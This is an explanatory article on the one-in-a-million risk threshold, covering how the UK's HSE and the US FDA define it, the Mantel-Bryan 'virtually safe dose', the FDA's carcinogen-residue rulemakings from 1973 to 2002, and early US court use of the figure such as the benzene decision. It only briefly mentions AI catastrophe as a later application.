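# The one-in-a-million risk threshold: its origins in regulation and its use for catastrophic AI risk

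## What does a one-in-a-million risk mean?

A one-in-a-million risk is a probability of 0.000001, usually written 10⁻⁶, that a particular harm will happen. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom treat risks of about this size as small enough to need little or no further action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the figure to decide how much residue of a cancer-causing animal drug may remain in meat, milk or eggs. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates work-related risks to employees and the public, uses it as a guideline and does not usually ask a company to do more if the risk of death is already below that level. More recently, people debating artificial intelligence have discussed the figure as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

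Britain's HSE uses one in a million to mean a person's chance of death per year, while the FDA uses it to mean a chance of cancer over a lifetime. The FDA's rule has no annual figure, so attributing "one in a million per year" to the FDA overstates the risk it allows by a factor of about seventy.

### What a risk figure has to specify

Much of the vocabulary comes from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a document for the general public that HSE revised in 1992. Strictly, it defines a risk as the probability of a specific harmful event, either within a stated period or as the outcome of a stated situation. A risk therefore can't be reduced to a single quantity, because it always includes at least a probability and an event. In practice, a reader needs to know what the harm is, who might suffer it, what its source is, and what period the probability covers.

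A one-in-a-million limit is easy to misread as a limit on the risk of death when it refers to another harm. In 1992 HSE advised against building a housing estate near a chemical works if a person there would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of receiving a "dangerous dose" of a chemical. The chance of dying from such a dose is lower than the chance of receiving one.

An average risk depends on whom it covers. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding. The national average risk of dying in a hang-glider might be one in twenty million, but that figure isn't useful because nearly everyone it covers never goes hang-gliding. The relevant risk is the risk to people who do. The same problem arises, less obviously, with gas. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's later and more general account of how it makes decisions, put the yearly risk of death from gas at 1 in 1.51 million,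 averaged over the population of Great Britain. It also pointed out that some landlords skip the safety checks on their heating systems, which leaves their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than the average.

Regulators mostly avoid the problem of averages by assessing the risk to a "hypothetical person". In an HSE assessment, this person has a fixed relation to the hazard, such as having the greatest exposure, or living at a given place and following an assumed pattern of life. An assessment may need several hypothetical people, one for each group the hazard could affect.

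HSE's one-in-a-million guideline covers the risk of death from one particular cause and doesn't cap the total risk from all causes. Someone living near ten plants that each just met the guideline would bear a risk of ten in a million a year. HSE faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Any reactor in a national programme could have an accident, so the combined risk from all the reactors matters as well as the risk from each.

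A one-in-a-million risk can also be stated per act, rather than per year or per lifetime. The University of Delaware's *Risks that increase probability of death by one in a million* reproduces a list by R. Wilson of activities that each add a one-in-a-million chance of death, which risk writers call a micromort. They include traveling 10 miles by bicycle, 300 miles by car or 1,000 miles by jet, and smoking 1.4 cigarettes. On Wilson's figure, someone who drives 6,000 miles a year takes that risk 20 times. The estimates are old, and some are surely out of date.

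### From a lifetime to a year

Converting between annual and lifetime risk takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a hazard carries the same chance *a* of killing a person in every year of a 70-year life, the length that regulators usually assume. The chance of surviving it for one year is 1 − *a*, and the chance of surviving it for all seventy is (1 − *a*)⁷⁰. The lifetime risk is whatever remains:

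lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)⁷⁰ ≈ 70*a*, when *a* is very small.

Over a 70-year lifetime, HSE's annual risk of 10⁻⁶ adds up to about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 14,300. The FDA's lifetime risk of 10⁻⁶ averages about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 1 in 70 million.

Multiplying an annual risk by 70 gives a good estimate of lifetime risk only when the annual risk is small. At 1 in 100 a year, it gives 70%, but the true figure is about 50%. At one in a million a year, the relative error is a few thousandths of one per cent.

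To see the size of the gap, suppose everyone in a country of 70 million people runs exactly the risk that the limit allows. Under HSE's figure, about 70 people die each year, or about 4,900 over seventy years. Under the FDA's, about 70 people get cancer over the same seventy years, or about one a year.

That factor of 70 depends on the assumed length of life. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a similar conversion, from lifetime risks to daily ones, that assumes around 30,000 days in a lifetime. That is about 82 years, which would make the two limits differ by a factor of about 82.

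Spreading the risk evenly over a lifetime is a bigger simplification, because the risk of dying from cancer changes over time. For workers who receive low doses of radiation over many years, HSE says the risk of death is essentially zero for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks 10 to 20 years after the exposure stops. HSE still averages the risk over the years of exposure, because it otherwise couldn't be compared with the risk of an accident such as falling off a roof. So 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ is a fair annual average for the FDA's limit, but a poor estimate of the risk in any given year.

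The two regulators also measure different harms, as the FDA counts cancers, including those that patients survive, while HSE counts deaths. The FDA's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), caps the lifetime risk of cancer in the test animals at one in a million, a level that the agency assumes represents no significant increase in risk to human consumers. HSE acknowledges that radiation can also cause non-fatal cancers and possibly hereditary defects, but it usually uses fatal cancers to measure the overall harm. The US National Academies, in a report on radiation, want estimates of both deaths and cases, because deaths are the most serious consequence and cases reflect the effect on public health more fully.

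The gap widens because the FDA's limit counts cancers while HSE's counts deaths. If half of the cancers were fatal (a round number, for illustration only), the FDA's limit would allow half as many deaths as cancers, and HSE's limit would be 140 times looser in deaths per year instead of 70. Cancer deaths also tend to come later in life than accidental ones. HSE estimated that a death from radiation-induced cancer typically shortens life by about 15 years and an accidental death by about 35, so it suggested that an analyst could give the cancer death 15/35, or roughly 0.43, of the weight of the accidental one. Seventy is therefore the smallest reasonable estimate of the ratio between the two limits, and it needs the fewest assumptions.

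### How small is one in a million?

One of HSE's comparisons likens a one-in-a-million risk to the chance of picking one specific grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains.

HSE's comparisons with other causes of death are more useful. In the 1992 edition, it put the annual risk of death at about 1 in 10 million from lightning and about 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home. The risk from electrocution at home was broadly the same as from gas. HSE's figure of 40 such deaths a year, in a population of some 56 million, works out at 0.7 in a million. Death on the roads was about a hundred times more likely than death from a gas fire or explosion at home.

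| Risk | Harm | Per year | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA limit for carcinogenic residues | Cancer | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Lightning | Death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 143,000 |
| HSE guideline; gas fire or explosion at home | Death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,300 |
| Road accident | Death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 |

Lightning is probably the first example of a freak death that most people would name. The FDA's limit, once annualised, is about a seventh of the lightning risk, while HSE's is ten times that risk, yet a person could reasonably call both limits tiny.

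Comparisons like these go out of date, so they are useful for little more than a sense of scale. By 2001 HSE put the lightning risk at 1 in 18.7 million, based on deaths in England and Wales between 1995 and 1999, and the gas figure had fallen to the 1 in 1.51 million already mentioned.

A one-in-a-million risk can also be compared with the risk of death people already face. In Britain around 1990, a 20-year-old man had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause, and a 60-year-old man had a 1 in 65 chance. An extra one-in-a-million risk would have raised the younger man's chance from about 909 in a million to 910. This comparison does not settle whether so small an addition justifies the limit.

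### One person's risk and everybody's

The risks described so far are all individual risks. **Individual risk** is the chance that a hazard harms one specified or hypothetical person in a stated period. Both regulators' limits apply to individual risk.

In outline, analysts calculate the risk from an industrial plant by first listing the ways it could fail and estimating how likely each one is, using records of component failures and allowances for human error. For each failure, they estimate how much gas, flammable material or radioactivity would escape and where the weather would carry it. They then place the hypothetical person at a particular spot, indoors or out, and estimate the dose and the chance that it kills. Finally, they add up the results for every significant failure to get a single number for a person at that spot, such as one in a million per year.

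Unlike that number, **societal risk** takes into account how many people would die together. It consists of the chances of accidents that would kill different numbers of people. A typical example is HSE's estimate that chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened somewhere in the world about 0.25 times a year, or once in four years. (A graph of such frequencies against the number of deaths is called an FN curve.) HSE has also used the term more broadly to include lost land, economic damage and political disruption, but in 2001 it settled on the risk of multiple deaths in a single event. Its working documents treat individual and societal risk separately. For example, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with sites that could have major accidents, has one diagram for individual risk, in deaths per year, and another for societal risk.

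A third measure, **expected deaths**, is the sum over all possible outcomes of the number of deaths in each outcome multiplied by its probability. Adding the individual risks of everyone exposed gives the same total. For example, according to HSE's figures, one millisievert of extra radiation dose carries a 5 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer, so that dose to each of 100,000 people means five expected deaths.

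Suppose a thousand people live near a plant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of it. In one version, the plant has small accidents that kill one neighbour at a time, about once in a thousand years. In the other, the only possible accident is an explosion that kills all thousand neighbours at once, with a probability of one in a million per year. The individual risk and the expected deaths, 0.001 a year, are the same in both versions, but the societal risk differs. A regulator who checked only the limit per person could not tell the two plants apart.

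### Tolerable, acceptable and too small to bother with

HSE distinguishes between tolerable and acceptable risks, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. People *tolerate* a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they expect whoever runs the hazard to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible. They *accept* a risk when they are "prepared to take it pretty well as it is". Most industrial risks that HSE permits are tolerable rather than acceptable. The law requires the operator to make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means spending on safety until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to what it would gain.

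Calling a risk "tolerable" is a judgement about society as a whole. HSE noted in 2001 that the term does not mean everyone would agree to take the risk or let others impose it on them.

HSE uses a risk of death of one in a million per year as the boundary between tolerable risks and **broadly acceptable** ones, which are low enough that it would not usually ask for further measures to reduce them. The figure is a guideline to be applied with common sense. It is still current, because HSE states on its website that the framework and its principles have not changed. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto web pages and did not intend to change those principles.

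American writing on risk uses a different term, ***de minimis***, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A *de minimis* risk is one that the law or a regulator treats as too small to act on. In practice, calling a risk "broadly acceptable" often leads to the same result, but HSE's category is a little more demanding. A company whose risks are broadly acceptable must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable, and HSE expects existing precautions to stay in place. In 1992, HSE called the risk at the boundary, one in a million a year, "not altogether negligible". It reserved the word "negligible" for the way people treat risks like lightning, at a tenth of that level.

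## How did the FDA settle on one in a million for carcinogens?

The FDA adopted one in a million in 1977, four years after proposing a limit a hundred times stricter. It needed a number because US law let farmers give some cancer-causing drugs to animals as long as "no residue" turned up in the food, and no chemical test can show that a food contains none.

### A ban and its exception

In 1958 Congress told the FDA to approve a food additive only if the manufacturer had shown that it was safe. Under the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, the agency could not call an additive safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", however small the dose. Richard Cooper, the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, explained in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) that this was much stricter than the law's general requirement of safety,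 which the FDA took to mean a "reasonable certainty of no harm" and never zero risk. Congress wrote similar clauses for colour additives and for drugs given to food animals.

The clause made some sense when nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told a House committee this in January 1960 and said he therefore had no basis for asking Congress to let him set one. Justice Department lawyers later collected this history in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). The opinion eventually led the FDA to rewrite its rule.

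Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that farmers used to make livestock grow faster, was the difficult case. It causes cancer, but an animal clears it quickly, so a test of the meat might find nothing. In 1962 Congress added an exception, later called the DES proviso, that allowed a carcinogenic drug in animal feed if it did not harm the animals and no residue turned up in the meat, milk or eggs. The FDA would decide which test methods were acceptable.

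Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that better tests would keep finding residues that older tests had missed. This had already happened once, with hormone-treated chickens, which the government spent $10 million taking off the market after somebody found residues in the skin of birds that officials had thought safe. Sullivan moved to strike the proviso, but the House rejected her amendment on a voice vote. Manufacturers, by contrast, feared that the FDA would adopt ever more sensitive tests and withdraw approvals it had already given. Flemming had promised them in 1960 that the agency would apply "the rule of reason".

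Neither the promise nor the proviso specified how sensitive a test had to be. Cooper put the question as "How hard do you have to look?" Every test has a limit of detection, an amount below which it can't detect the substance. If the FDA had required a test that could confirm the total absence of a residue, no drug could have qualified and the exception would have been useless. But accepting any test would have let a company pass by using an insensitive one.

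Joseph Rodricks, who joined the FDA as a laboratory scientist in 1965, ran into the same difficulty with aflatoxins, a group of carcinogens that moulds produce in peanuts and other crops. In his memoir of the period, *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), he recalled that the agency set its aflatoxin limit at the lowest level chemists could detect. As their methods improved in the early 1970s, it cut the limit by a third, and by 1972 they could detect a tenth of the new limit. Lowering the limit to that level would have meant discarding a large part of some crops. Rodricks also thought it made no sense that a potent carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one because it was harder to detect.

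### Mantel and Bryan's "virtually safe" dose

Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, and W. Ray Bryan, both of the National Cancer Institute, had already proposed a possible solution in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961). Because no experiment can establish absolute safety, they proposed that regulators instead choose a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety". They suggested 1 in 100 million and said the figure was arbitrary.

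They also argued that demanding absolute safety could leave people *less* safe. Since nobody can demonstrate it, a regulator ends up accepting a clean result from a fair-sized experiment, say 100 mice with no tumours. But 100 clean mice don't prove very much. If the true risk at that dose is *P*, the chance that all 100 mice escape is (1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰. Mantel and Bryan looked for the risk at which so lucky a result would happen only 1% of the time:

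(1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *P* ≈ 0.045.

The experiment is therefore compatible with a risk of 4.5%, or about 1 in 22. With 1,000 mice and no tumours, the upper limit falls to about 0.46%. To show directly, with the same 99% assurance, that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100 million, an investigator would need some 460 million mice without a single tumour. Even that might not work, because a few of so many mice would almost certainly develop unusual illnesses by chance, and the investigator could not rule out the drug as the cause.

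So the experimenter has to test high doses and calculate downwards, and the answer depends on the shape of the curve between the doses in the experiment and the far lower doses that people would eat. Mantel and Bryan used a probit curve, which behaves as if each animal had its own tolerance for the substance and the logarithms of those tolerances followed a bell curve. On this curve any risk corresponds to a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell. For the experiment with 100 clean mice, the calculation runs as follows:

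1. Take the upper limit on the risk at the tested dose, 4.5%. It lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle.
2. Take the target risk, 1 in 100 million. It lies 5.612 standard deviations below the middle.
3. Subtract to get the distance between them, 3.917 standard deviations.
4. Assume that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation. The dose must then fall by a factor of 10^3.917, which is about 8,300.

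The **virtually safe dose** is thus 1/8,300 of the dose the mice received. If 10 of the 100 mice do develop tumours, the same method gives an upper limit on the risk of 19.2% and a virtually safe dose of 1/55,000 of the tested dose. For methylcholanthrene, a carcinogen for which Bryan had data from 1943, the virtually safe dose was 0.00000009 milligrams per mouse.

A company could get a higher limit by running a bigger experiment. If none of 10 mice develop tumours, the permitted dose is 1/190,000 of the tested dose, and if none of 1,000 do, it is 1/1,000. Mantel and Bryan liked this feature because weak evidence would produce a low limit, so a regulator would not have to dictate the size of the study.

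The fourth step is the weak point. Mantel and Bryan chose a slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose because it was shallower than the slopes experimenters usually see. Antibiotics have slopes of about 3, and ordinary poisons have slopes of 10 to 50 or more. With a shallow slope, risk falls slowly as the dose falls, so the dose has to be cut further. The method stays on the safe side as long as the true curve's average slope over the whole range is at least one. Nobody can check whether it is, because experiments can't reach that range.

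They could offer only judgement and experience with several species as a guide to how a mouse's risk translates into a person's. They advised beginning as if the animals were the population to protect. The FDA did the same, which is why its limit still refers to the risk to test animals.

### The same experiment with a straight line

The main alternative is simpler. It assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, and no dose is small enough to be harmless.

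Take the 100 clean mice again, with their upper limit of 4.5%. To bring the risk down to one in a million on a straight line, divide the dose by 0.045/0.000001, which is 45,000. To reach 1 in 100 million, divide it by 4.5 million. Repeating the Mantel-Bryan calculation for a target of one in a million (4.753 standard deviations below the middle) gives a divisor of about 1,100. The permitted doses, as fractions of the dose tested, are then:

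| Target lifetime risk | Mantel-Bryan, slope of one | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1/8,300 | 1/4,500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1/1,100 | 1/45,000 |

The choice of curve affects the permitted dose at least as much as the choice of target risk. Under Mantel and Bryan's curve, a target a hundred times looser raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. Switching to the straight line while keeping the target at one in a million cuts the dose about fortyfold. The FDA both relaxed the target from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million and switched to the straight line, which together would make the limit about five times stricter than the original.

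The table also shows a problem with the probit curve. Mantel and Bryan's divisor of 8,300 is supposed to cut the risk by a factor of 4.5 million. If the risk really fell only in proportion to the dose, the "virtually safe" dose would carry a risk of about 1 in 180,000, more than 500 times the target. On their scale, this proportional relationship has an average slope of about 0.6 over this range, so it fails the one condition they needed. Rodricks recalled that several publications pointed out in the 1970s that the Mantel-Bryan method could not guarantee an upper bound on the risk at low doses, while a linear model could.

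### 1973: one in 100 million

The FDA first defined "no residue" numerically in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register on 19 July 1973 (38 FR 19226). Under the proposal, if tests showed that a drug caused cancer in animals, the FDA would use the Mantel-Bryan procedure to calculate how sensitive the test for its residues had to be.

1 in 100 million appeared there in brackets, as an example of a "minimal probability of risk to an individual". The agency called the resulting exposure level "arbitrary but conservative", much as Mantel and Bryan had.

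But the FDA proposed to estimate the slope from each drug's own experiments, using the lower 90% confidence limit of that estimate, instead of assuming a slope of one. Mantel and Bryan had specifically warned against relying on observed slopes. Laboratory mice are inbred and react much alike, which makes the curve steep, while people vary and may show a shallower one. With a slope of two, the divisor in the worked example drops from 8,300 to about 90. A confidence limit accounts for chance variation in one experiment, but it can't correct for a curve that changes shape at untested doses.

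The FDA also adjusted the calculation for what people eat. Hardly anyone eats turkey kidneys every day, so a residue in them would reach a consumer less often than the same residue in beef. The agency planned to base these adjustments on the people who ate the most of a food rather than the average. It would also allow for how farmers used the drug. If the disease it treated affected at most 10% of animals, the FDA put a consumer's chance of continuous daily exposure at no more than 0.1. A risk of 1 in 10 million under continuous exposure would then give a true risk of 1 in 100 million.

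### 1977 and 1979: one in a million, and the reasons

In the final rule of 22 February 1977 (42 FR 10412), the Commissioner of Food and Drugs kept the Mantel-Bryan calculation but raised its target risk to one in a million, describing a risk of that size as "of insignificant public health concern". *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an unsigned set of research notes, transcribes the key passages of this notice and its successor.

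To give a sense of scale, the FDA noted that the average American's chance of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. This compares an annual risk of death with a lifetime risk of cancer. Over 70 years, 1 in 4,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 58, which is some 17,000 times the FDA's limit of one in a million. Without adjusting for the different periods, the ratio is only 250, so the FDA's comparison understated how small its limit was relative to the risk on the roads.

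Although the FDA had published the 1977 rule as final, it proposed the scheme again on 20 March 1979 (44 FR 17070) and explained the one-in-a-million figure at more length. Many commenters on the 1973 proposal had called 1 in 100 million unnecessarily conservative, and the Commissioner had come to agree that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health", meaning that it would have kept useful drugs off the market and prevented very few cancers, if any.

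The agency then said that it had set the acceptable level of risk as high as possible without significantly increasing the human cancer risk, so that farmers and manufacturers could keep using the carcinogenic drugs and additives that Congress had meant to allow.

The one-in-a-million figure doesn't follow from this test. Under it, a regulator looks for the largest risk that is still insignificant and stops there. The FDA admitted it had trouble choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If both were insignificant, 1 in 10,000 fit the test better, but the agency picked 1 in a million as the more conservative way to protect health. The choice fell well inside the range of outside suggestions, which ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million over a lifetime, but it involved a good deal of discretion.

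In 1979 the FDA also gave a reason for using a numerical risk level at all. For ordinary poisons, toxicologists had long found a dose that did no visible harm to animals and divided it by a safety factor. Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA developed this approach around 1950, believing that most chemicals do no harm below some threshold dose. A safety factor gives a "safe" level without requiring anyone to state what risk remains. The Commissioner concluded that for carcinogens, the agency had to address the level of risk directly.

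### Peter Barton Hutt's part

In his memoir, Rodricks credits one in a million to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel. He recalls taking a three-page memo about detection limits to Leo Friedman, the head of the FDA's toxicology division, in the late summer of 1974. Friedman gave him half a dozen papers, including Mantel and Bryan's. Rodricks invited Mantel to give a seminar at the agency and spent several months with two FDA statisticians applying the Mantel-Bryan method to aflatoxin. Hutt then had long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists, and proposed defining a safe dose as one with a lifetime risk below one in a million. Hutt used to joke that the FDA didn't permit doses of added carcinogens that were only "virtually" safe.

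Rodricks's first-hand account of who argued for the number is valuable, and it fits the dates. Hutt was general counsel through 1975, and the agency adopted one in a million in early 1977. Rodricks also acknowledges that the figure was a policy choice, not a scientific finding.

In 1977 the Commissioner tied the one-in-a-million figure to the Mantel-Bryan calculation, and the FDA did not write a linear model into that year's rule. In his memoir, however, Rodricks has Hutt proposing the figure together with a linear, no-threshold model, and describes the 1977 regulation as the result. Hutt may well have favoured a linear model earlier. The FDA later adopted one and kept the same number, so the two changes could easily have merged in memory after forty years. The choice of model made a substantial difference to the drug limits. In the worked example above, the dose permitted at a one-in-a-million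 risk is about forty times higher on the Mantel-Bryan curve than on a straight line.

The FDA had named the Mantel-Bryan procedure in its July 1973 proposal, a year before Rodricks met Friedman at the seminar. The memoir describes how Rodricks came across the idea, but someone else at the agency already knew of it.

### Why the rule took until 1987

Cooper, who was chief counsel when the FDA issued the 1979 proposal, gave two reasons why the scheme was still not final in 1985. The subject had technical problems, and the demands on companies looked "wildly impractical" for most of the products concerned. A manufacturer would have had to supply data on cancer rates at several doses, identify the compounds into which an animal's body converted the drug, and develop chemical tests sensitive enough to find them. Cooper did not explain why the final rule of 1977 had gone back to being a proposal.

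The FDA used the number in the meantime. In 1979, after a long administrative hearing, it banned DES in livestock. According to Rodricks, this was partly because residues in food did not meet the new risk-based criteria. In the decision, published in the Federal Register of 21 September 1979, the FDA found that the manufacturers had not met their burden of proof on residues.

A year later the agency reached the opposite conclusion about lead acetate, the colouring in a men's hair dye. Lead causes cancer in animals that eat it, but in a radioactive tracer study about half a microgram passed through the scalp with each application, compared with a normal background of 35 micrograms or more in the blood. The FDA approved the dye, partly because the estimated lifetime cancer risk was well below the one in a million in its own unfinished proposal. Cooper thought that years of work on the proposal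 had made the agency's staff used to calculating risks, even without a final rule.

The FDA issued a revised proposal in October 1985 and the final rule on 31 December 1987, at 52 FR 49572. By then it had moved to a form of straight-line extrapolation. A second set of unsigned notes, *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, describes the procedure. Statisticians fit a curve to the animal data to find the dose that gives tumours to 1% of the animals. They then take the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at that dose and draw a straight line from there to zero. If the upper limit were 2%, the dose for a risk of one in a million would be 1/20,000 of the 1% tumour dose.

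The FDA now used the fitted curve only about as far down as the data reached, and assumed that risk was proportional to dose below that. This avoided a fault in the 1973 version, in which the slope of the curve in the tested range determined the result millions of times below that range. The agency regarded the result as an upper bound on the risk. One commenter put the true risk somewhere between one in a million and a much lower level that nobody could determine. The agency acknowledged that the results of a risk assessment look precise but partly depend on scientific and policy judgements.

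The FDA reported a "clear consensus" among commenters that risks of around one in a million were insignificant. Commenters agreed less about higher levels, though some thought that 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might be insignificant too. The agency was now choosing a level to which hardly anyone objected, whereas in 1979 it had looked for the highest insignificant risk. It softened its test accordingly, requiring the permitted risk to be "high enough" to allow the use of carcinogenic drugs and additives, rather than "as high as possible".

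### How a lifetime risk becomes a test of meat

An inspector cannot directly measure a one-in-a-million risk in a piece of liver, so the rule converts the risk, in several steps, into a concentration that a laboratory can measure. Title 21, Part 500, Subpart E of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the steps.

The FDA uses the animal experiments to calculate the concentration in the animals' whole diet that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It does this separately for each substance tested, since the body may turn one drug into several compounds, and takes the lowest concentration as *S*ₒ, the limit for the whole human diet. Because meat, milk and eggs are only part of what people eat, the FDA then allows a higher concentration, *S*ₘ, in each particular food. Suppose *S*ₒ is one part per billion. If beef makes up a fifth of the diet and no other food contains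 the drug, beef could contain five parts per billion without the whole diet exceeding the limit.

Next, the company treats animals with the drug, stops, and measures how fast the residues disappear from each edible tissue. The FDA uses these data to choose one compound, the marker residue, and one tissue to test for it. It then calculates *R*ₘ, the concentration of the marker when the cancer-causing residues have fallen to *S*ₘ. The company must supply a test that can reliably detect and identify the marker at that concentration. The same data show how long a farmer must wait after the last dose before slaughtering the animal or selling its milk.

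Under the 1987 version, meat legally contained "no residue" if the residues were below the permitted concentration. The FDA called this an operational definition. It reasoned that it could never conclude that no trace of a drug remained, so "no residue" had to mean something a laboratory could check. It distinguished this reasoning from a *de minimis* argument, which courts rejected for other carcinogenic additives.

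### The Justice Department's objection

Under the operational definition, an inspector could use the approved test to detect and measure the drug in a piece of meat and still correctly report "no residue" if the amount was small enough.

In December 1994 the FDA's parent department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which had its own duties under the same Act, asked the Justice Department whether this was legal. The Office of Legal Counsel replied on 13 October 1995 that it was not. Congress had written that no residue "will be found" by an approved method, so the Office concluded that any residue found by such a method counted, "however insignificant". It noted that Flemming, whose department had drafted the proviso, had spoken of drugs that leave no residue and are "therefore perfectly safe for man", but had also held that nobody could name a safe dose of a carcinogen. These statements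 are consistent only if he meant no residue at all, or at least none that the approved test could find.

The same opinion let the FDA keep most of its scheme. The agency could refuse to approve a test too crude to detect residues at the one-in-a-million level, and it did not have to adopt a more sensitive test each time one became available. Flemming's old promise to the manufacturers helped decide the second point, since it implied that the FDA might know of a better test and decline to require it.

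The lawyers conceded in a footnote that their answer might change little in practice. If the FDA approved a test that could detect residues only down to the one-in-a-million level, a clean result would have practically the same consequences as "no residue" under the old definition. But they objected that Congress had told the agency to decide by looking for residues, and the FDA could not substitute a different procedure just because it led to a similar decision.

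### The rule since 2002

The FDA took more than six years to respond. In January 2002 it published *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* as a proposal, and received no comments. Companies had little at stake, because hardly any of them used the limit for its original purpose, even though settling on the number had taken fifteen years of argument. They had asked for approval of carcinogenic compounds in only a few cases since 1987, and the agency thought this was probably partly because they worried about how the public would react.

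The final version, FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* of December 2002, deleted the operational definition. One in a million had been the standard for whether meat passed, but since then it has been used to set how sensitive the test must be. A company's method must be able to detect the marker residue at *R*ₘ or below, and the meat passes only if an inspector using that method finds none.

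A more sensitive test can now put a company at a disadvantage. Suppose *R*ₘ is ten parts per billion and the approved test can confirm the marker at two. Meat with five parts per billion would have passed under the 1987 definition, but today it fails, and farmers must wait longer before slaughter. The FDA recognised that waiting periods might lengthen for some drugs and expected the cost to be very small. One in a million is now the loosest standard a drug can face under the ordinary procedure, and the actual standard is stricter whenever the test can confirm the marker below *R*ₘ.

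This was still the position in August 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, "no residue" means that the marker is below the limit of detection of the approved test, and the FDA calculates how sensitive the test must be from a lifetime risk of one in a million in the test animals. A company may propose a different statistical procedure, however, and the Commissioner may waive the risk level if it can't reasonably apply to a particular compound. The Commissioner may waive any other requirement of the subpart on the same condition, except the requirement for a test that can detect the residue.

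That section also still refers to the earlier scheme. It requires companies to submit a method for monitoring compliance with "FDA's operational definition of no residue". The January 2002 proposal would have removed the phrase, but the final rule amended only the paragraphs after it, so the phrase remains more than twenty years after the definition was removed.

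## How did US courts and other agencies use the FDA's number?

The FDA adopted one in a million to set how sensitive a test for drug residues had to be. Within fifteen years, US officials had also used the number to decide whether a lipstick dye was legal, whether pesticide residues could stay in raisins, and when a chemical plant needed tighter controls. Depending on the rule, it is a limit that nobody may exceed, a trigger that requires an agency to act, or a goal that the agency pursues as far as cost and technology allow. Judges refused to let agencies use it where Congress had banned carcinogens outright.

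### The power to ignore trifles

The *de minimis* maxim is also a rule of American law that lets an agency exempt trivial cases from a statute even if Congress wrote no exemption. Judge Harold Leventhal gave the rule its modern form in *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. Unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid", Leventhal wrote, an agency could probably make an exemption "when the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". An agency can't use this power to override a clear command from Congress. It also can't make an exemption just because a regulation's costs exceed its benefits, since the benefit itself has to be trivial.

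Leventhal applied similar reasoning to food in *Monsanto v. Kennedy* the same year. The court held that the FDA could disregard acrylonitrile, a chemical that seeps into drinks from containers made with it, if the amount was too small to matter to public health. Neither ruling set a numerical threshold, and Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, point out that the *Monsanto* court never defined a *de minimis* risk. An agency that wanted to apply the doctrine to carcinogens therefore had to decide what risk counted as trivial, and the FDA already had a figure for that.

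### The benzene decision

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the related question of how large a risk must be before an agency may regulate it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards, had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to reduce workers' exposure to any carcinogen as far as feasible unless someone could show that a higher level was safe. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA declined to rely on that estimate and said it had to choose the most protective level.

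The Court struck down the new standard. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a "significant" risk. He wrote that if the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from taking a drink of chlorinated water, the risk clearly wasn't significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Stevens left OSHA to decide where between those odds a risk becomes significant, and said that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket".

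Sadowitz and Graham treat both figures as lifetime risks, but Stevens's one in a billion is the risk from a single drink of water. Someone who takes four drinks a day for 70 years takes about 102,000 drinks, so their lifetime risk would be about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the FDA's lifetime limit of one in a million and a tenth of the risk in the benzene example. Stevens's two figures are therefore much closer together than they look, and the FDA's limit is below both.

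The industry's own estimate wasn't obviously trivial either. Two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers is an annual risk of 1 in 90,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The plurality didn't say whether a risk of that size would be significant, but objected that OSHA had never made a finding of significant risk.

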